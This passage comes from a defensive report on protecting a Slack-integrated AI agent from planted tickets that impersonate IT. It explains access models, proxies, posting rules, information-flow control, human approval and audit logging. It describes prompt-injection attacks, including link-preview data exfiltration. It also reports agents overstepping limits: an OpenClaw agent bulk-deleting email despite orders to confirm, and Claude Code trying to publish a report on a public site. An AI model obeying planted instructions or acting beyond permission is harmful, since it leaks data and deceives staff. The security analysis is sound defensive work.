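Claude Tag mostly uses agent identity. An owner of the company's Claude organisation creates a bundle of connections, such as to a code repository and a customer database. The owner then attaches the bundle to a channel, a workspace or all of Slack. Channels inherit the workspace's access unless the owner changes it.

Claude may be able to do more in an engineering channel than in a general one, but within a channel it has the same access no matter who asks. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual. An employee who isn't allowed to open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the owner has given the channel access to it.

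Each private channel has its own identity, with separate access and memory, while the public channels in a workspace share one. This gives the help-desk company a reason to make its help channel private. If Claude read a planted ticket there, whoever planted it could use only that channel's connections, and what Claude learned from the ticket should not appear elsewhere.

In one-to-one direct messages, by contrast, Claude uses delegated identity. It runs on the user's Claude account, with that user's connections, and other systems attribute most of its work to the user, though code changes on GitHub still appear under Claude's name. Anthropic suggests using direct messages for tasks that don't belong in a shared channel, such as drafting an email.

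#### Who can direct Claude

By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can give Claude a task, even without a Claude account. Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* explains how companies on its Enterprise plan can limit this by role. Claude then doesn't act on requests from excluded members. If an excluded member replies in someone else's thread, Claude receives notice of the reply but not its text.

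Withholding the text is a stronger protection than telling the model to distrust it, because the model can't follow instructions it never receives. But this only covers messages the excluded person posts in Slack. If a permitted employee asks Claude to summarise a customer's ticket, the customer's words still reach the model.

Claude doesn't operate in channels shared with other companies, and by default it stays out of any channel with a guest. But anyone can invite it into a public channel, and no list blocks such invitations in advance. An owner can set a channel to "Off" so that Claude won't respond there even if someone invites it back. The documentation covers only responses, so a company should test whether Claude can still post there while working on a task from another channel.

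#### Tenable's analysis of shared access

Tenable, a security company that describes itself as an Anthropic partner, examined this model in July 2026. Its main concern was that membership of a Slack channel now also works as an access control. Employees often add colleagues to a channel without much thought, but a new member may then be able to direct an agent with access to company databases. Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that in a public channel "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control".

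Tenable also reports that Claude's connections to some services, such as Google Drive, reuse the credential of the administrator or owner who set them up. If administrators connect their own accounts, people in a shared channel may be able to reach those administrators' documents through Claude. This complicates Anthropic's statement in June that a shared channel could never give people access to someone's private documents, because Claude used no personal credentials there. A company can avoid this risk by creating a separate account for Claude in each service.

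Tenable does see an advantage in shared access. Employees can't lend Claude their own privileges, so it can write only where an administrator has allowed it. Tenable advises companies to review a channel's members and connections together, let only named administrators add people to sensitive channels, and use per-user access where the task allows it.

#### Checks on the person asking

In June, Anthropic said it planned to add an "identity-aware overlay", which would let Claude act only if both the channel's access and the requester's own permissions allowed it. Anthropic also planned a way for users to approve single actions. The overlay does not seem to have shipped. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's documentation described no such check and still included the statement that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". Claude Tag was still in public beta.

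Anthropic has meanwhile let Claude use an employee's own connections for a task the employee gives it in a channel, once the employee agrees. This feature is easy to confuse with the overlay, but it extends what Claude can reach for that task, whereas the overlay would restrict Claude to what the channel and the employee can both reach. So the June assurance about private documents now depends partly on employees approving the right things.

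Anthropic limits the feature so that Claude uses only the channel's access for other people's requests in the same thread. Anthropic also designed Claude to treat what others post there as information for the task, not as instructions, though Claude may not always do so.

The planned overlay would help the help-desk company only in some cases. Suppose an ordinary employee asks for a summary of the planted ticket, and the ticket gets the agent to attempt an all-staff announcement. The overlay could block the announcement if it recognised that this employee may not post to all staff. If an IT employee made the same request, the announcement would pass both checks. If the agent starts work whenever a ticket arrives, the overlay may have no requester whose permissions it can check.

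### Keeping the token from the model

Claude Tag also keeps the credentials for connected systems away from the model. For each thread, Anthropic creates a sandbox, an isolated environment where Claude can run code and work on files. When Claude needs something from another system, most requests pass through a program called Agent Proxy at the edge of the sandbox. The program checks whether the rules allow the destination, blocks the request if they don't, and otherwise adds any credential it needs. Neither the model nor the sandbox receives the credential. (Requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy.)

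Keeping the credential outside the sandbox protects well against theft. A planted instruction can't make a model reveal a secret it never had, whereas testers at Life360 did get agents to reveal part of a service account's credentials. Even an attacker who controlled everything in the sandbox would not obtain a credential to use later from another computer, so the company could stop the attack by stopping the agent.

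It doesn't prevent misuse, because the attacker doesn't need to hold the credential. In the help-desk example, the planted ticket leads the model to request a post, and the posting tool adds the token as it would for any other post. Tymshare's customer didn't need to hold the compiler's permission either.

An administrator can prevent some misuse with a proxy that lets Claude read from a service but not send it changes, because these normally use different types of web request. But this rule can't distinguish a proper Slack post from a planted one, because both use the same type of request, token and destination, and differ only in the text of the message.

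## Limiting what a post may contain

A company that wants to stop planted posts also has to control what its agent's posts may contain. The posting tool is a good place to set these limits because it runs after the model has written the message, and no wording in a customer's ticket can change the tool's rules. The table lists five rules the help-desk company could build into it.

| Rule | What it blocks | What still passes |
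|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Wording that nobody at the company wrote in advance | A template with a false value, such as an outage that isn't happening |
| A list of allowed link destinations | Links to an attacker's own site | Harmful pages on an allowed site, and telephone numbers |
| Full addresses instead of masked links | Links whose visible text hides where they lead | A lookalike address that readers don't examine |
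| No channel-wide mentions | A notification to every member | The message itself |
| A limit on posts per hour | Floods of messages | The first planted post |

Restricting the bot to templates is the only limit that does much against a false statement in plain words, such as "IT will phone you today to ask for your password". Blocking links and mentions doesn't stop that sentence because it contains neither, and a rate limit doesn't help because one post is enough.

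### Templates, links and mentions

A template for outages might read "[Service] is unavailable and IT is investigating". The model picks the service from a list of the company's 30 systems, and the code supplies everything else. An outsider who steered the model could announce a false email outage, which would be a nuisance, but could not ask anyone to sign in. Templates work well for outage notices, which all have much the same form, but poorly for the agent's 140 daily replies, because employees ask questions that nobody foresaw.

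A template has to cover every field that people see. When an app builds a message from structured blocks, Slack uses a separate `text` field for notifications, and screen readers normally read that field instead of the blocks. If the company fixed the blocks but let the model write the `text` field, a planted sentence could appear in notifications while the channel showed the approved wording.

Where possible, the list of allowed links should contain specific pages rather than whole sites. In LevelBlue's 2020 demonstration, the fake notice linked to Slack's own page for installing an app, so a list that allowed all of Slack's site would have let the link through. Allowing all of a site where anyone can publish a document or form has the same weakness.

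Slack's message format lets an app display any words in place of a link's address. The phishing link in PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI, for example, appeared as an invitation to reauthenticate. The posting tool can replace these words with the full address and delete the codes for mentions such as @channel and @here. It should also keep Slack's `link_names` option turned off, because that option turns the typed names of user groups into mentions. Slack accepts text in more than one format, and a filter written for one may miss links in another, so the tool should use a single format.

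A limit on posts is easy to set because the agent's normal volume is known. Its 140 replies come to about 18 an hour over an eight-hour day, so a limit of 40 an hour would rarely interfere. With that limit, sending a direct message to all 2,000 employees would take 50 hours instead of under seven minutes.

### Link previews

A link in a message can leak data before anyone clicks it. Slack may show a preview of the linked page, which it calls unfurling. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* explains that its servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content is there. If planted text gets an agent to add a password to the end of an address on the attacker's site, Slack's request delivers the password, and the attacker reads it in the site's log. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passed on a warning about this from the security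 researcher Johann Rehberger and noted that Discord fetches links too.

Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, later described this flaw in a widely used program. The blog's 2025 *Security Advisory* concerns a Slack server for the Model Context Protocol that Anthropic had published as a reference example, separate from the server that Slack offers. A company could configure Anthropic's server to post in only one private channel, and might then think it safe to let an agent post without supervision.

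In the blog's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document and post the summary to the team. The document contained an instruction to copy the latest message from another channel into a link. Claude posted the link in a private channel, and Slack fetched it without anyone clicking anything, which sent the message to the test server outside the company. The attacker needed no access to either channel. In a second demonstration, invisible characters in a source code file made Claude Code leak a secret key from the developer's computer.

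The researcher reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons, and did not plan to fix it. The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, so the advisory warned that tens of thousands of installations might be vulnerable.

To prevent link previews, developers should explicitly set both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false on every post, which Slack says stops it from fetching the link. Setting only one may not be enough, because the first covers text pages, the second covers images, video and audio, and Slack fetches the page to learn which it is. Slack's documentation is also inconsistent about the default. Its main text says that Slack previews all links that apps post, but one of its examples shows a link to a text page that gets no preview unless the app asks for one. Members can hide previews for themselves,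 according to Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences*, but a company shouldn't rely on this because it changes only what that member sees.

Other combinations of agent and chat service have leaked data this way. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that the agent OpenClaw was exposed by default on Telegram until the user changed a setting. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* adds that PromptArmor's results included Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio and some Slack bots. These results came from a public test in which people reported which agent they had used, so they show that the leak happens but don't measure how often it happens.

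Link previews can also be used for impersonation. Slack builds a preview from a description that the page's owner writes and displays it with the agent's post, so an attacker could put text under the agent's name that the posting tool never checked. Turning previews off prevents this too, but doesn't protect a reader who clicks the link. A list of allowed destinations protects against both risks, provided the attacker controls none of the pages on it.

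### Keeping a record of where text came from

All these rules apply to the finished message, and no simple program can tell whether a sentence in it is true. Information-flow control is based instead on whose text influenced the message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives the reason that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone."

Each piece of text carries a label that records its source. When software combines two pieces, it gives the result a label that reflects both. Before the agent uses a tool, a program checks the labels against the company's rules and allows or blocks the action. The idea comes from computer security research of the 1970s.

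The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything made from both is untrusted. A more informative label lists everyone who may have contributed. Writing *W*(*x*) for the possible writers of a text *x*, the rule for a reply based on a ticket and a help article is

*W*(reply) = *W*(ticket) ∪ *W*(article).

If a customer wrote the ticket and IT staff wrote the article, the reply's label contains both. The company could then allow an all-staff announcement only if everyone in *W*(announcement) is entitled to make one. This rule is close to the definition of impersonation used here, since it depends on who influenced the content.

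This is difficult with language models because software can't reliably trace which part of a model's input affected which word of its output. The cautious choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. But then, once an agent has read one ticket, everything it writes is untrusted and it can do very little. Two systems published in 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, avoid this by hiding the ticket from the model that makes the decisions.

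### A ticket in CaMeL

CaMeL, developed by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the three fit together. Suppose an employee asks the help-desk agent to summarise a ticket in the help channel, and the ticket contains the planted instruction to make all staff sign in again.

1. The planning model sees the employee's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, obtains a summary and posts it in the help channel.
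2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the ticket and stores the text in a variable, a named container, with a tag for its source.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the ticket and writes the summary. It has no tools. The interpreter stores the summary in another variable, which also carries the customer's tag.
4. Before posting, the interpreter applies the company's rule, which is a piece of ordinary code. The rule can see that the channel came from the employee and the summary partly from the customer, and it can allow that combination in the help channel.

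The quarantined model may well follow the planted instruction, but it can only change the summary. It can't send instructions back to the planning model, and the program has no step that posts to all staff. The worst result is a false or misleading summary in the channel the employee chose.

### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, in which the planning model decides its next step as it goes. The software shows the model trusted results and puts untrusted ones in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. The model may also read a variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. By contrast, a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

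FIDES also offers an intermediate option, in which the planner sends a question to the quarantined model and software restricts the form of the answer. In the help-desk example, the question might be whether the ticket describes an outage. A yes-or-no answer limits the customer's influence to one bit, which is too little to contain a planted message. A choice among 30 services would give the customer about five bits. If the planner used the answer to fill the outage template, a dishonest customer could cause a false outage notice but couldn't write any part of it.

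### Test results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using an attack in which the attacker knows the names of the agent's tools. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent followed 152 planted instructions. FIDES followed 21 with its rules switched off and none with them switched on.

That zero offers limited reassurance to a company worried about impersonation. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on, all in the Slack tasks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and discounted several kinds, including attacks whose action the rules permitted. Their Slack rule allowed a post influenced by untrusted text if everyone in the channel was allowed to read the information and the message contained no untrusted link, so it would allow a false announcement in plain text.

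The rule also had an exception that allowed untrusted links in a message if the planner had decided to post it without reading any outside text. In the help-desk example, a summary containing the phishing link would pass. These rules are sensible for preventing data theft and hijacking of the agent's actions, which was the purpose of the tests, but the help-desk company would need stricter ones.

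Agents completed far fewer tasks under these limits. This table shows the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3% | 87.6% |
| Labels and rules, with nothing hidden from the planner | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with its rules on | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Hiding text in variables more than doubled what an agent could do under the rules, but FIDES still completed only about half of the tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo for systems of this kind, including CaMeL, so the Slack tasks seem unusually hard for FIDES. Both models in the table are old, and some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, which newer models may do less often.

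### Whether such an agent can still summarise

A rule can let outside text fill one part of a post and keep it out of the others. A help-desk agent, which exists to pass on what customers write, could still do its job under this rule, but a rule that barred outside text from every part would make it useless.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of three emails to be sent as a Slack message. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, has the quarantined model store a summary in another, and sends that summary to the person the user named. The planner never reads the emails, so they can't affect who receives the message, but they can still affect what it contains. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that one email could make the summary empty.

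For the help-desk agent, the company could divide a post as follows:

- The channel and any recipient come from the employee's request or from fixed code.
- The only link leads to the ticket, and code builds it from the ticket's number.
- Code writes a heading, such as "Customer's report, not checked by IT".
- The summary goes below the heading, and the customer's text may influence it freely.

Code should also remove links and mentions from the summary, limit its length, and keep it visibly separate from the rest of the post. Otherwise, text in a planted ticket could look like the end of the quotation followed by a new notice from IT. The heading keeps the post from presenting the customer's claim as the company's, though a careless reader might still act on it.

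Labels can also help when the harm comes later. FIDES passes labels on to whatever a tool stores. A payroll number that came from a customer would still carry the customer's label weeks later, and a rule could stop the agent from posting it as the company's own information.

The objection is stronger for tasks where the agent must read something to decide what to do. Costa and colleagues put 42.9% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks in this group, and a request like "Deal with this ticket" also belongs there. A restricted question, such as whether to use the outage template, is enough for some of these requests, but an agent that must follow a customer's detailed account step by step has to read it.

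Labels may also be wrong. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a channel, Slack records the employee as the author, and software that relies on that record will treat the email as trusted. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. Both systems are also designed for honest users, so they don't protect against an employee who asks the agent for a false announcement.

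### Successors in 2026

PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the planning model the rules so that it can try to do the task without breaking them. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

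PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. These tasks suit PRUDENTIA's design because an agent can post a comment the user asked for without reading what strangers wrote on the page.

Another weakness is that CaMeL checks its rules only as each tool call comes up. Checking a whole plan in advance is hard because CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that several features of that language make programs difficult to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026) adds a formal language for rules about the order of events, to try to verify a plan before it starts. A help-desk company might use such a rule to require that a request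 from IT staff come before any announcement.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, finds that the extra steps this approach requires slow agents enough to limit their use where people expect quick answers. It also calls for better principles for deciding when software may safely relax a label.

PRUDENTIA relaxes a label by asking the user. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, and the software then treats its text as trusted. This saves a lot of clicking, but it would be dangerous for the help-desk agent, because if an employee endorsed a ticket without noticing the planted line, the software would trust that line as much as the employee's own request.

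## Message approval, audit records and correction

The rules in the previous section can remove a link or fix a destination, but they may still let through a false sentence in plain words. Someone who knows the company is more likely to spot it. Message approval requires a named person to accept a message before the agent's software posts it. How well this works depends on who that person is, what they see, and whether the software posts exactly what they accepted.

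### What the approver accepts

The approver should be someone entitled to make that kind of post through the account. At the help-desk company, IT staff may make announcements, so an IT employee can approve one. An ordinary employee who asked the agent to summarise a ticket can't approve an announcement, even if the agent proposed it while working for them.

The approver needs to see:

- the final text, including the separate text that Slack uses for notifications
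- the full address of every link
- the channel and roughly how many people will read the message there
- who or what started the task, and which tickets or other outside text the agent read during it

Ordinary code should supply the last two items, or a planted ticket could make the approver read that IT had requested a routine notice.

For the planted ticket in the help-desk example, the source is probably the most useful item. A message telling staff to sign in again could well be genuine, but it looks much less so when a line beside it shows that the task began with a customer's ticket and that nobody in IT had asked for an announcement.

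When the agent proposes a post, the posting tool should save the complete request and, after approval, send that saved copy. If the model could rewrite the message after approval, readers might get a different message from the one approved. Each approval should cover one post and expire fairly soon, because a post such as an outage notice may become false within hours. Slack lets an app edit its own messages, so edits also need a new approval. An approval screen can mislead the approver if it displays something different from what the software then does.

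### Why the model can't run the check

Instructing the agent to request approval before it posts is the easiest method to set up, but the model might skip the request, or planted text might lead it to treat the post as already approved.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email in bulk from the Gmail inbox of Summer Yue, who leads work on AI safety and alignment at Meta. No attacker was involved, and she had told the agent to confirm with her before taking any action. Gupta, in *Meta AI agent goes rogue, leaks sensitive company and user data*, quotes her as saying she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

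The approval check belongs in a separate program that holds the bot token. The model can propose a post, but only this program can send it, and only after the approver presses a button. The data Slack sends the app identifies the member who pressed the button. The word "approved" typed in a thread is much weaker evidence of approval, because the model may confuse it with the same word in a ticket.

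Anthropic built a similar separation into Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that decides in place of a person whether certain actions may go ahead. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files or web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly.

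Judging an action without its context works well if the action would be wrong whatever led to it, such as sending passwords to an unknown website. An announcement is harder to judge this way, so a human approver usually needs to see the ticket that prompted it, clearly marked as a customer's text.

### How carefully people approve

Data from Claude Code, which asks users for permission before running many commands, show how often people approve such requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and it described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

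Most of the commands were probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would have accepted nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show carelessness, and the important measure is how often people notice a bad command.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

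The testers worked in a special environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the classifier by default. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

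A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. A company that introduces message approval should expect its reviewers to want the same shortcuts, so it should probably not offer an "always allow" button.

People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gives some support for asking for approval only rarely, but users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan.

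Commentators mostly accepted Anthropic's diagnosis but disagreed about the remedy. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* interpreted Anthropic's 93% figure as an admission that human review was not working as designed, but added no measurements of its own. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the classifier was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

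Willison was more doubtful that the classifier would stop attacks. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack hidden in the ordinary setup steps of a software package, and he didn't see how any classifier could stop it. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. In March he had written that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections because they don't behave the same way every time.

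Anthropic's earlier test supports some of this caution. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. An automated check on announcements would likewise have to determine whether an authorised person had actually requested them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

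### Approving every post, some posts, or drafts

The help-desk company could require approval for all of the agent's 150 daily posts, or only for the 10 that go outside the help channel. It could also have the agent draft those 10 for an IT employee to send. The table uses a review time of one minute per post, including a look at the ticket.

| Policy | Posts to review each day | Reviewer's time | What it misses |
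|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every post | 150 | 2 hours 30 minutes | Planted posts that a tired reviewer accepts |
| Approve posts outside the help channel | 10 | 10 minutes | All planted posts in the help channel, and some elsewhere |
| Leave those 10 as drafts | 10 | Slightly over 10 minutes | The same, if the employee sends drafts without reading them |

Over 250 working days, a reviewer who has to check every post before it goes out would read 37,500 posts. If one of them is planted, the reviewer has to notice it among the rest. Under the second policy, the reviewer would read 2,500 posts.

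The testers' results allow a rough estimate of the effect this difference might have. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of planted posts among the first 50 posts of the day and 5% after that. Someone who reviews all 150 would catch 9% on average, while someone who reviews only 10 would catch 17%. At the click rate used earlier, a planted post leads about 168 people to click in the all-staff channel and about three in the help channel.

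Reviewing only 10 posts a day would then prevent about 29 clicks on average per planted all-staff post, compared with 15 if the reviewer read everything. Reading everything would prevent about 0.3 clicks per planted help-channel post, so it would prevent more clicks overall only if attackers targeted the help channel roughly 45 times as often as the whole staff.

These numbers come from programmers looking at commands, so they don't predict how well IT staff would judge announcements. IT employees often know what their department has planned, so they might catch most fake notices. A click in the help channel may also do more damage if the person who clicks has access to many systems. The comparison mainly shows that when more posts require approval, reviewers can catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

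Code should decide which posts need approval, using facts such as the destination, a link that isn't on the allowed list, or a mention of the whole channel. If the model judged the risk, an attacker could try to make it class a fake announcement as routine. Outage notices that come from monitoring data and use a fixed template could go out without approval, so that a notice about a failure at night isn't delayed until someone wakes up to approve it.

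The company could also have a classifier like Anthropic's screen the 140 daily replies in the help channel. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary coding work. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about one reply every two days, a small nuisance. But nobody has shown that such a classifier can recognise a false announcement.

Drafts require the most deliberate approval, because the employee has to send the message themselves. If it goes out from the employee's own account, readers know who is responsible for it. But if the employee sends a draft planted by an attacker without reading it properly, the attacker's message appears under a colleague's name and picture, which may be more persuasive than the bot's. Drafts therefore suit rare posts to large audiences, and only if the sender treats the text as their own.

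### When Claude Tag asks for approval

Claude Tag asks for approval mainly to protect an employee's private information. When a task in a channel needs one of the employee's own connections, such as their calendar, Claude shows a prompt that only they can see. According to Anthropic, they can choose between three answers:

- "Allow" lets Claude use the connection and post the result, unless a check flags it as sensitive.
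- "Allow with review" makes Claude show the employee every result before posting it.
- "Don't allow" refuses the request.

The employee can save either of the first two answers for future tasks in every channel, and Claude then starts work without asking. On the Enterprise plan, but not the Team plan, an administrator can require review of every message that uses a personal connection.

The automatic check is meant to prevent leaks. It looks for passwords, pay records, legal material, unannounced plans and similar topics, so it could miss a false announcement that contains nothing confidential. Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee" and notes that it doesn't consider whether other people in the channel are allowed to see the information. An owner can add topics, so a company could try adding requests to sign in or make a payment.

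This review would help only a little in the help-desk example, because it applies to results that use an employee's own connections, while the agent reads tickets and posts through the company's accounts. The person who made the request also approves the result, and may not have the authority to make an announcement.

Scheduled jobs need even less approval. In July 2026, Pluto Security had an ordinary channel member ask Claude, in plain language, to set up a daily job. Claude created it immediately, without asking for confirmation or a second person's approval. The job would keep running if that member left the company, but not if someone removed them from the channel.

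Anthropic designed the product to let any channel member create scheduled jobs, as its permissions table shows. A job can access only what the channel can. The weakness is that one request produces a long series of posts that nobody reviews. A company could reasonably require approval when someone creates a job, covering what the job reads, where it posts and when it ends.

Anthropic advises users to check everything Claude produces in a new channel at first, then let it finish more work alone as the results prove reliable. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but a month of good summaries is weak evidence about how the agent will treat a planted ticket, because it may not have received one yet.

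### Posts that no attacker planned

Approval also matters when no outsider is involved. In March 2026, an in-house agent at Meta answered an employee's technical question on an internal forum with bad advice. An engineer had used the agent to analyse the question but had not approved the reply, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), which drew on Meta's internal messages and an incident report.

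An employee followed the advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorized staff. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that the exposure lasted about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and gave it the company's second-highest severity rating, but said that "no user data was mishandled".

The main facts are therefore well supported, though most later articles mostly repeat The Information or The Verge. The coverage leaves some doubt about what the engineer intended. According to a passage from The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), the reply was meant only for the person who requested it, but it is unclear whether that person planned to post it.

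Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, argued that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. A footer on the post disclosed this, and the employee's reply showed that they had understood it. Clayton added that the problem would have been prevented if the engineer who acted on the advice had made further checks.

This is fair, since a person could have given the same bad advice, but the reader didn't check the answer despite a correct label and a disclaimer. If the agent had needed approval to post, the engineer could have stopped the answer, but might also have missed the mistake and approved it. The incident was not impersonation, because nobody chose the false advice.

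Meta's later agent, Muse, has also acted without being asked. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that employees worried it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes one example, in which Muse sent an employee a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. These employees' reports of surprising messages don't establish that Muse gave anyone's data to another person.

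Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude Code tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Claude was trying to finish its assigned task, so training it to ignore planted instructions would not have prevented this.

### Tracing a post to its cause

After a bad post, the company needs to know who or what set the agent to work and what the agent had read. Slack's copy of the message shows only the account, the channel and the time. For the rest, the company needs a record that connects:

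- the exact message sent, with the channel and timestamp that Slack returned
- the invoker, whether an employee or an event
- a copy of everything the agent read, including its saved notes and where each came from
- the agent's tool calls
- the approver, if there was one, and what the approval screen showed them

The company should keep copies of the text, not just links to it, because the author may delete the original, as the attacker did in the theft from Grok's wallet. The software around the model should write the record, and the agent should not have permission to change it. Since the record will contain customers' messages and perhaps passwords, few people should be able to read it.

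An audit record can show that the agent read a certain ticket before it posted, but not that the ticket caused the post. Investigators can test whether it did by running the task several times in a separate workspace, with and without the ticket. One run would prove little, because the model may respond differently each time.

Pluto Security found that Claude Tag's network log recorded only some of Claude's activity. When Claude contacted an outside website at someone's request, the log recorded who had asked and linked to the Slack thread. But it left out traffic to GitHub and traffic over the Model Context Protocol, which many of Claude's tools use. Pluto had Claude create an issue on GitHub and found no record of it in the log. A scheduled job that posted to Slack also left no entry.

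This matters a good deal for impersonation because the missing entries include the posts themselves. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* stated in July that the log excluded both kinds of traffic. Other Anthropic pages made the log seem more complete. *What is Claude Tag?*, for instance, tells customers that the audit view lists all network calls made under the agent's identity.

Pluto and Anthropic also differ on whether scheduled jobs show who created them. Pluto reported that the list of jobs didn't name their creators, while Anthropic's July documentation says the creator appears in each job's "View details" window. Pluto may have looked only at the list, or Anthropic may have changed the page. An administrator can check this in their own workspace by opening one job.

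By December 2026, Anthropic was describing the network log as "best effort" and warning that Claude may have made a request even if the log has no entry for it. There is still no log of every task and who asked for it, but Enterprise customers can now read full transcripts of Claude's sessions if they have turned on the Compliance API. The transcripts include prompts, tool calls and results, so they should contain the text of a planted ticket. A company on the Team plan has to reconstruct what happened from Slack threads and the logs of each connected service.

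### What to do after a bad post

Suppose the planted announcement has reached the all-staff channel. The company should do five things, roughly in this order.

1. **Stop the agent.** Otherwise it may post again, or reassure colleagues who ask whether the announcement is real. Someone should be able to do this from a phone with a control that doesn't depend on the model. With Claude Tag, any member can remove Claude from a channel unless the Slack administrator has restricted this, and an owner can set the channel to "Off". Asking Claude to stay quiet relies on the model to comply.

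2. **Revoke its access.** The company should cancel the bot token and any credentials the agent used for other systems. Anthropic warns that a running Claude Tag session may keep a revoked credential for a short time, which is another reason to stop the agent first.

3. **Preserve the records.** Someone should save the message, its replies, the ticket, the agent's notes and the session transcript before anyone tidies up. They should not uninstall Claude Tag at this stage. Anthropic's documentation on restricting it says that uninstalling deletes no data, but its help page says that conversations disappear from Claude within 30 days of uninstalling. Until Anthropic clears this up, it is safer to assume that they will disappear.

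4. **Correct the message.** An administrator should remove the harmful link and put a correction where people saw the announcement. Deleting the post without explanation would protect those who hadn't read it yet, but those who had would never learn that it was false.

5. **Warn readers through another account.** The warning should come from a named person in IT, because readers can't tell whether the bot is under control again. It should say which message was false and what to do after clicking the link. An email can reach people who saw the notification and then closed Slack.

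One person working through the list might take half an hour to reach the warning, and most of the clicks could happen in that time. If a second person is available, they should send the warning as soon as the agent has stopped. A company can draft the warning in advance and practise on a test channel.

The company should check the agent's notes and scheduled jobs before bringing it back. Removing Claude Tag from a channel doesn't delete its notes or jobs, and adding it again restores them. If the attacker's text has reached the notes, the agent could repeat that text once it is restored.

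### Responsibility for what a bot says

A company may be legally responsible for what its bot tells people. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel and refused to pay.

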